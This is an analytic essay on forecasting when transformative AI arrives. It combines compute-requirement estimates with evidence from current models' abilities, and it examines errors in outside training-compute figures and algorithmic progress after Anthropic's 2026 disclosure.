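These updates all assume that everyone can tell whether transformative AI has arrived. In September 2026, people began openly disputing whether it had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

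Astra's abilities are strong but uneven. It scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, it scores 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests and 62.7% with the standard setup. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. But Astra scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks.

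People disagree about whether systems like this are AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) concludes that Astra met a definition of "competent" AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Google DeepMind's scale also has a "competent" level, but Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that its 2025 update put AI one level lower, at "emerging" AGI.

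The choice of definition can move a forecast by years. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. That difference of more than three years is about ten times as large as the shift in the forecast from a factor-of-two error in today's compute.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which makes it a somewhat firmer idea than AGI. Hadshar reports one measurable definition, which requires world output in some year to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. This clearly hasn't happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave it only a 3.75% chance of happening by 2070, but Epoch AI's model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by that year when Hadshar used the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithms.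 The superforecasters may have distrusted the model, but the model also estimates when developers will have enough compute, which could be long before the economy grows by 15% in a year.

If the effects take time to appear, their absence rules out less. Suppose they become visible two years after a developer trains a transformative system. In the invented example, the forecaster can then rule out only requirements below 10^26, the level reached two years ago, which leaves 12 orders of magnitude. The chance that someone has already trained such a system is 2/12, or 17%. The chance that its effects become visible within three years is 3/12, or 25%, down from 30% with no delay.

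There may also be no clear moment of arrival. According to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find a turning point, even in hindsight. One way around this is to forecast several narrower events. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each milestone, a forecaster can cut the low end of her range for the compute it needs until AI reaches it, then replace the range with an estimate of the compute it took.

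## Learning from what present systems can do

The absence of transformative AI rules out only the low end of the range of possible compute requirements, but the abilities of existing models are evidence about the rest. If a model trained with 10^28 effective FLOP can already do a good part of a researcher's job, a requirement of 10^38 becomes less plausible, whereas if it can barely hold a conversation, a requirement of 10^29 does. The main reply to the claim that compute tracking is pointless is that analysts who know how much compute went into a model can compare that with what the model can do, and so estimate how much more transformative AI would take.

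### Insects and primates

Cotra made a rough version of this check in 2020 by extending her comparison between models and the human brain to smaller models and smaller brains. If transformative AI needed about ten orders of magnitude more compute than she thought, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds, and developers might already have been able to afford transformative AI for several years. She therefore thought it fairly unlikely that her estimates were off by several orders of magnitude, though she called the comparison cursory.

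The animal comparison assumes a particular relationship between the size of a brain and the compute needed to train its equivalent. In Cotra's model, training compute grows roughly as model size to the power 1.8, so an error of ten orders of magnitude in compute corresponds to an error of about 5.6 orders in size. The comparison could expose an error that large, but only if the rest of her calculation is right. It provides no evidence about horizon length, the other main source of uncertainty in her estimate.

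Even if it is sound, a check that rules out errors of ten orders of magnitude in either direction still leaves a range of nearly twenty. It's also hard to say which animal a language model resembles, since GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph but couldn't navigate as a bee does.

### How much of AI research AI can already do

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson compared AI with human work instead. He asked how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can readily do all of them. "Readily" means that an organization could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if it made this a priority. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 effective FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but he considered anything from one to eight orders plausible.

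His evidence for the size of this gap was mixed. GPT-3 had about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. A comparison with brains gave a smaller estimate. A 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points if the trend held that far, which seemed like enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as big might need 100 times as much training compute, or two orders. But the gap could also be larger, because AI might learn the first fifth of tasks from feedback every ten seconds and need feedback over a month for the rest. The difference in horizon alone would then exceed five orders.

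The 2025 update to Davidson's model, on which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relied, used this gap to estimate the requirement from the AI systems of late 2024:

1. **Estimate their effective compute.** Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Threefold algorithmic progress a year since 2022, the reference year, raises this to about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the author guessed the models' sizes from the prices that customers paid to use them. The working figure for the best systems was about 10^27.
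2. **Estimate the share of AI research tasks they could automate.** The author's central guess was 2.5%.
3. **Add the rest of the gap.** Davidson's figures put six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, two to reach 20% and four more after that. Getting from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings, and three of them remain after 2.5%, which is about 1.4 of the first two orders. With the other four, the total is a little over 5.3 orders, and the requirement comes to about 2 × 10^32.

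Davidson had assumed 10^36, so this lowers the requirement by 3.7 orders. The next table shows how the forecast changes.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years if growth is unchanged, but by only six if faster growth is already assumed. The update's headline date of around 2030 is later than 2028 because it averages over several scenarios, including one in which progress slows sharply.

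The author admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. The best support was METR's finding that models of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts on AI research tasks when both had roughly four hours. As a sanity check, the author also reasoned that if AI could do 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay roughly $500 a month for it, an amount that seemed, if anything, too low.

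The exact share doesn't matter much within the range the author considered. Repeating the calculation with 1% gives a requirement of 10^33, and 10% gives about 3 × 10^31, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The size of the gap matters more. In the update's conservative scenario, AI can do 1% of the tasks and the gap is eight orders instead of six, so the requirement rises to 10^35.

### From task length to effective compute

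The AI Futures Model starts from a measurement instead of a guessed share. It forecasts a nearer milestone, the automated coder, defined as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. When AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, the forecast for this milestone was three to five years later than in the group's earlier model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before fully automating coding.

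The measurement is METR's task length, or time horizon, which METR has estimated for models released over several years. The modelers estimate how effective compute grew over the same years and plot the time horizon against effective compute. They then extend the line to the horizon they think an automated coder needs and read off the corresponding compute. According to one of them, the model uses time horizons only for this, and they could have taken the figure from Bio Anchors instead.

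Suppose that today's best AI succeeds 80% of the time at one-hour tasks, and that an automated coder would need to succeed as often at tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do at that success rate, would have to double about 11 times. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. If the horizon doubles every four months, each order of magnitude brings three doublings, and an automated coder would need about 3.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best AI. If the horizon doubles every five and a half months, each order of magnitude brings 2.2 doublings, and an automated coder would need about five orders of magnitude more.

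Those two doubling times come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to four, and another, Eli Lifland, shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These and some smaller changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

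The result also depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. In the example above, 11 doublings of four months each take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 27 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to this setting, which could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

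The modelers accepted much of this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other ways to estimate the compute an automated coder needs. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of one means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one.

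In the simplest version, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. An uplift of 20 is easier to understand as a target than an infinite time horizon, but today's uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. If the other two estimates stay the same, the automated coder is 33 months away with an uplift of 1.2 today and 13 months away with an uplift of 4.

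The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The modelers extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% interval was June 2027 to October 2070.

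### Combining the evidence with the earlier range

In the invented example, the range from 10^28 to 10^38 has an average exponent of 33 and a spread of 2.9 orders of magnitude. Suppose the forecaster now studies existing models, as the 2025 update did, and concludes that transformative AI needs 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute than today's level of 10^28. Her new estimate of the requirement is then 10^33.3, and she thinks it has a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

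If the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped, Bayes' rule combines them by giving each a weight of one divided by the square of its spread:

weight of the earlier range = 1 / 2.9² = 0.12

weight of the capability evidence = 1 / 1.5² = 0.44

new estimate = (0.12 × 33 + 0.44 × 33.3) / 0.56 = 33.2

new spread = 1 / √0.56 = 1.3

The capability evidence gets 79% of the total weight. It hardly moves the central estimate, but it cuts the spread in arrival time from 2.9 years to 1.3. As a result, the chance of arrival within three years falls from 30% to about 5%, and the chance within seven years rises from 70% to about 91%. If she had instead concluded that transformative AI was only two orders of magnitude away, with the same spread, the chance of arrival within three years would have risen to about 60%.

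This result depends on the spread of 1.5, which is itself a judgment. If 3 would have been more honest, the new spread is 2.1, a much smaller improvement. She would also be counting the same evidence twice if she had already considered the abilities of current models when she chose the original range. In that case, the two estimates aren't independent and the true spread is wider than 1.3.

### Why today's level cancels out

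An exact figure for today's compute should be more useful when the range for the compute required is narrower. A tenfold error in today's figure widened the forecast by only 6% when the spread was 2.9. By the same formula, that error should widen a forecast with a spread of 1.3 by about 25%.

But that formula applies only to independent errors. Here the forecaster set the requirement by adding a gap to today's level, so an error in the level cancels, as it did for the forecaster who expected transformative AI to take a million times today's compute. If G is the gap in orders of magnitude, then

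R = C + G

years until arrival = (R − C) / g = (C + G − C) / g = G / g

Today's level, C, has dropped out, and only the gap and the growth rate remain.

The cancellation is only partial once she combines this estimate with her earlier range, which didn't depend on today's level. The capability evidence has 79% of the weight, so an error in C shifts the requirement by 79% of that error, and the remaining 21% affects the date. A factor-of-two error moves arrival by 0.06 years (about three weeks), compared with 0.3 years (nearly four months) if the requirement were fixed. Critics of compute tracking are right that the exact level hardly matters, and this partial cancellation is a second reason why. But it doesn't follow that the forecast has to stay ten orders of magnitude wide.

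The AI Futures Model has this cancellation built in. Its website now shows progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the modelers treat as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets the scale so that today's effective compute equals 161 points and its current growth equals 15 points a year. If an automated coder required 190 points, for example, it would be 29 points away, or 1.9 years at that rate, however many FLOP the 161 points represent. The modelers switched to the index partly because nobody can define effective compute without a measure of capability.

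Today's level of compute cancels only if the forecaster uses the same figure for it when setting the requirement and when projecting growth. The 2025 update measured its requirement from 10^27 effective FLOP in late 2024, but Davidson's interactive model calculates its own path for compute from 2022. If that path had reached only 10^26 by late 2024, the forecast would have included an extra order of magnitude that developers had already covered, adding nearly a year at twelvefold growth a year.

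### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Estimating the gap requires some idea of how much better AI gets as compute grows. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares AI with the range of ability among people in the same profession. It roughly estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves a model by a little over one standard deviation. A person at the median who improved by one standard deviation would overtake about a third of the profession. The same increase in effective compute also allows three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

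The estimate comes mainly from exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. GPT-4 probably had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. The pattern was similar for OpenAI's reasoning models, which improved by about one standard deviation at competitive programming and competition mathematics from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

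Other comparisons give larger gains. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests two to six standard deviations for each order of magnitude of training compute, and the progress of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, suggests two to four. Redwood Research prefers an estimate of about one standard deviation but considers it very uncertain.

Suppose AI is now as good as the median member of a profession of two million people, and transformative AI would have to be as good as the best. The difference is about five standard deviations in skill. Closing it would take about five more orders of magnitude of training compute if each order of magnitude improves AI by one standard deviation, but about 1.7 if each improves it by three.

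These calculations use the ratio between two models' compute, so an error cancels out if it affects both models by the same factor, but an error in only one can shift the forecast considerably. Suppose the newer model is one standard deviation better and used ten times the compute, but analysts overestimate its compute by a factor of two. They conclude that gaining one standard deviation took a 20-fold increase, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The estimated gap then grows from five orders to 6.5, which makes the forecast date a year and a half later if compute grows by one order a year.

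Comparing models that are further apart makes the estimate of the gap less sensitive to error. If the two models really differ by three orders of magnitude and three standard deviations, a factor-of-two error changes the gap from 5 orders to 5.5, a difference of half a year. A long, consistent record of many training runs is therefore more useful for estimating the gap than a very exact figure for the latest one.

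### Doubts about the evidence

In Davidson's share-of-tasks measure, AI advances steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. But if most tasks are similar and a few need something that current training doesn't provide, success at the similar tasks is weak evidence that AI can do the others. The 2025 update treats a smooth curve as a defensible simplification, while allowing that real progress would have jumps and lulls.

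A critic of Davidson's model found that it makes a strong assumption about this curve. If a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32, the first few percent of tasks become easier, and AI reaches 6% automation about two and a half years sooner. A forecaster who sees AI doing a few percent of tasks unexpectedly early could therefore conclude either that full automation is close or that the last tasks are exceptionally hard. The critic regarded this as an accident of the code and wrote an alternative curve in which the early tasks keep their difficulty. But any forecast that goes from 2.5% to a date for 100% has to assume some curve, and there is little data on its upper part.

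Measured abilities are also an uncertain guide. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated this 50% horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her forecast much too conservative. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's test has few very long tasks, and the best models can now do nearly all of the others, so the measurement has become less precise as the models have improved.

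The right scale for capability is also unclear. Another critic points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so the step to 12 hours was larger, in hours, than all earlier progress in AI. In doublings, it was an ordinary step of about 1.3. The critic compares this with school exams, where someone who scores six out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because the distance between two models depends on the formula that converts test scores into points. Different formulas could fit past scores equally well but give different distances to transformative AI.

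Finally, the best data come from a narrow set of skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found faster progress on three of them since the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Much of the work that transformative AI would have to do is hard to check automatically, so forecasts based on coding benchmarks could easily predict its arrival too early.

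These are good reasons to use a wide spread for the capability evidence, perhaps wider than 1.5, but not to ignore it. Even a spread of 3 narrows the invented forecast by more than a quarter.

### Extrapolating capabilities without compute

If the level of compute cancels out, a forecaster might wonder whether she needs compute at all. She could plot capabilities against time and extend the line. The algebra supports her, up to a point. Suppose AI has to gain P more points on some capability scale, and each order of magnitude of effective compute adds k points. The gap is then P / k orders. Compute grows by g orders a year, so capability rises by k × g points a year, and

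years until arrival = (P / k) / g = P / (k × g)

She can measure k × g directly as the yearly rise in capability, without knowing k or g. In the automated-coder example, 11 doublings of four months each take 44 months whether effective compute grows fivefold or fiftyfold a year. She also doesn't have to estimate algorithmic progress, which is difficult.

Extrapolating the capability trend works as long as the rate of improvement stays the same, and that rate has changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who has only the capability trend can see that the rate has changed, but she has to guess whether it will change again. If she also tracks compute, she can sometimes anticipate a change from companies' budgets and building plans.

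Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for two years, then at half that rate. The automated coder is 3.7 orders of magnitude away, so the first two take two years and the remaining 1.7 take 3.4 years, for a total of 5.4 years. Someone who extended the capability trend would still forecast 3.7 years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this kind of correction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which assessed their scenario of how AI might develop up to 2027. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted towards slower progress before allowing for AI's own contribution to research.

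That contribution turned out to be larger than they had thought. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model.

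They responded by rerunning the model's simulations and keeping only those that matched the new estimate, a way of applying Bayes' rule to a complicated model. The milestone this time was a superhuman AI researcher, roughly AI that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May 2026 to have been only 1.2, the median moved later, because growth is usually slower in those simulations.

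Direct extrapolation gave later dates than February. Extending recent gains in research judgment in a straight line put the milestone in July or September 2027, and fitting an exponential to employees' own reports of how much AI helped them put it in mid-2028. Neither method accounts for AI speeding up research further as it improves. Lifland and colleagues all now expect the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. But their forecasting model had just given what happened a probability of less than 4%, which is a reason to trust its forecasts less, and they could not reach firm conclusions about why it had been wrong.

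Records of chips and data centers probably would not have shown most of this acceleration, because AI can improve algorithms without any increase in physical compute. But the records still help to identify the cause. If capabilities improve faster while physical compute grows at its usual rate, the likelier cause is better algorithms, and the acceleration could last longer than if a company were buying chips faster. Improvement that comes from faster chip purchases should slow when the company runs short of money or chips.

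## Checking whether the compute figures can be trusted

Records of training runs can help explain a change in AI progress only if the figures are roughly right. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed enough about its models to check some outside estimates, which turned out to be too high.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give formulas for two methods. One counts the operations in the model:

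training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Each connection needs a multiplication and an addition, which gives the 2. Adjusting the model after a guess takes about twice as much work as making the guess, so both together take about three times as much, which gives the 3. In a language model, the connections are roughly the parameters and the examples are tokens. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, each seen once, therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation.

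The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that a run achieves. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. The run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization and about 8 × 10^25 at 50%. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models, but say they are uncertain about it. Few developers publish the real value. In an analysis of what drives growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

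Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia's H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format changes the estimate by a factor of two. When the format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. These errors multiply, so an analyst who overestimates both the number of chips and their utilization by 50%, and also gets the format wrong, can end up with an estimate 4.5 times the true figure.

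Epoch AI's labels allow for errors of this size. Figures labelled "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" should be accurate to within factors of 3, 10 and 30 respectively, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the labels now refer to 90% confidence intervals. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 2 for a "Confident" figure, 4 for a "Likely" one and 8 for a "Speculative" one. The factor-of-two error in the invented example therefore matches the "Confident" label, and many figures for secretive companies will have larger errors.

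The intervals apply to one model at a time, so they don't show whether analysts have made the same wrong assumption about every model from a company.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had taken considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which outsiders' estimates often leave out.

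According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish commented on the disclosure the same day, saying that training compute tracks the pace of frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June.

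Anthropic gave an upper limit on training compute for most of its models, but no figure for any individual model. The limit is enough to show that some estimates were wrong, but not by how much. It also provides little evidence about other companies. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their data.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes and training costs on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Nesov later worked out, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which assumptions would have to change if the true figure were about a quarter of that.

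| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The last revised figure follows from the counting formula. Training compute is 6rN², where N is the number of active parameters and r is the number of training tokens per active parameter. Halving r halves the total, and cutting N by 31% roughly halves it again because compute depends on the square of N. The hardware method gives nearly the same answer, since half as many chips running at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations. Each of Nesov's original assumptions was off by a factor of two or less, but together they produced a fourfold error.

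Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the disclosure, and other combinations would fit too, so the revised guess is not a measurement. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. The current level in the forecasting formula refers to the largest runs, so that figure could still be right. But the disclosure does show that the most capable models don't always come from the largest runs, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

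### What the error does to a forecast

If the figure for today's largest runs is three times too high, the error is 0.48 orders of magnitude. With compute growing by one order a year, transformative AI would arrive about half a year later than forecast. If the forecaster extends the ten-order range down to the corrected level, the chance of arrival within three years falls only from 30% to 29%.

A threefold error matters more in a forecast of physical compute. For example, Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If all estimates of training compute were three times too high and compute grew fivefold a year, models would reach that threshold about eight months later than projected.

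An error that grows over time distorts the forecast more than a constant one. Suppose the estimates were accurate three years ago and have gradually drifted to three times the true value. A factor of three is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the estimates overstate growth by 0.16 orders of magnitude a year. If they show physical compute growing fivefold a year, the true rate is about 3.5-fold. In the invented example, correcting the growth rate from 1 to 0.84 orders of magnitude a year lowers the three-year chance from 30% to 25% and lengthens the time to cross the range from 10 years to 12.

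Anthropic hasn't published a series of compute figures that would show whether the overestimate grew. Nesov's revisions suggest that it stayed fairly constant. Nesov cut the Opus 4 guess fourfold, and also cut the compute expected for a leading model's initial training run in 2027 fourfold, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27. The 2027 run is therefore still expected to be about 20 times as large as Opus 4's.

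Even a growing error may hardly affect the growth rate of effective compute. Correcting the compute figures doesn't change the models' test scores, so if compute contributed less to those scores than analysts thought, algorithms must have contributed more. In this example, physical growth falls from 0.70 to 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, while algorithmic progress rises from 0.48 (threefold) to 0.64 (4.3-fold). The total stays at 1.18, but algorithms' share of it rises from 41% to 54%.

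The correction cancels out only if the estimate of how much extra compute helps comes from models whose compute is known independently. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on Meta's Llama models, so errors in Claude's compute figures wouldn't affect it. But if a forecaster instead adds an assumed threefold rate of algorithmic progress to the physical growth she measures, correcting her physical figures lowers her total from 1.18 to 1.02.

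The split between compute and algorithms also affects what she should expect if chip supplies run short. Even if algorithms play a larger role, a shortage can still slow progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so four times as much research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast with the same labor. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that a company would buy to keep up with more productive researchers.

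The compute total for a final training run excludes research compute. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is about 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of the rest serves customers, but an analyst who follows only final training runs misses nearly all the compute that could be improving algorithms.

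### The larger error in effective compute

Errors in counting operations are small compared with the uncertainty about how much algorithms have improved. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one operation after five years achieves as much as 3^5, or 243, did at the start, compared with 6^5, or 7,776, if efficiency grows sixfold each year. These figures differ by a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, while a threefold error in physical compute is only about 0.5 orders of magnitude.

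The true rate could also be lower than threefold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

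The table applies the three rates to a run of 10^26 operations and a requirement of 10^33 effective FLOP that assumes the algorithms of five years ago. It keeps future growth at one order of magnitude a year so that only the conversion varies.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain over five years | Effective compute | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold a year | 24 | 2 × 10^27 | 5.6 |
| 3-fold a year | 243 | 2 × 10^28 | 4.6 |
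| 6-fold a year | 7,776 | 8 × 10^29 | 3.1 |

Patel and Han's result may be so low partly because their models were small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that help more as training runs get bigger. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by only 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by four times at 10^25, so testing it at the smaller size would miss most of the gain. Patel and Han also used only public recipes and data, and leading companies presumably have better ones.

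A forecaster can reduce the conversion error by choosing a compute requirement based on recent algorithms. Over one year, assuming sixfold rather than threefold algorithmic progress changes the conversion by only a factor of two. Cotra's requirements are based on 2020 algorithms, so using them requires estimating about six years of progress. A requirement based on the abilities of this year's models needs almost no conversion.

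### Whether pretraining loss is a better gauge

Loss, the average error of a language model's predictions, partly avoids this problem. It falls both when developers use more compute and when they find a better design or better data, so nobody has to estimate the two effects separately. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained on text but haven't yet had reinforcement learning. He proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety limits.

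OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, loss fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates range from four to ten times as fast, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

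Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the data as evidence that larger or better pretraining still pays off. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and rapid improvement started with GPT-5.3.

That long flat stretch suggests a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) treats as the null hypothesis. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it accumulated chips and research ideas, then solved the problem and used them all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI then had another five or six months before GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two larger runs.

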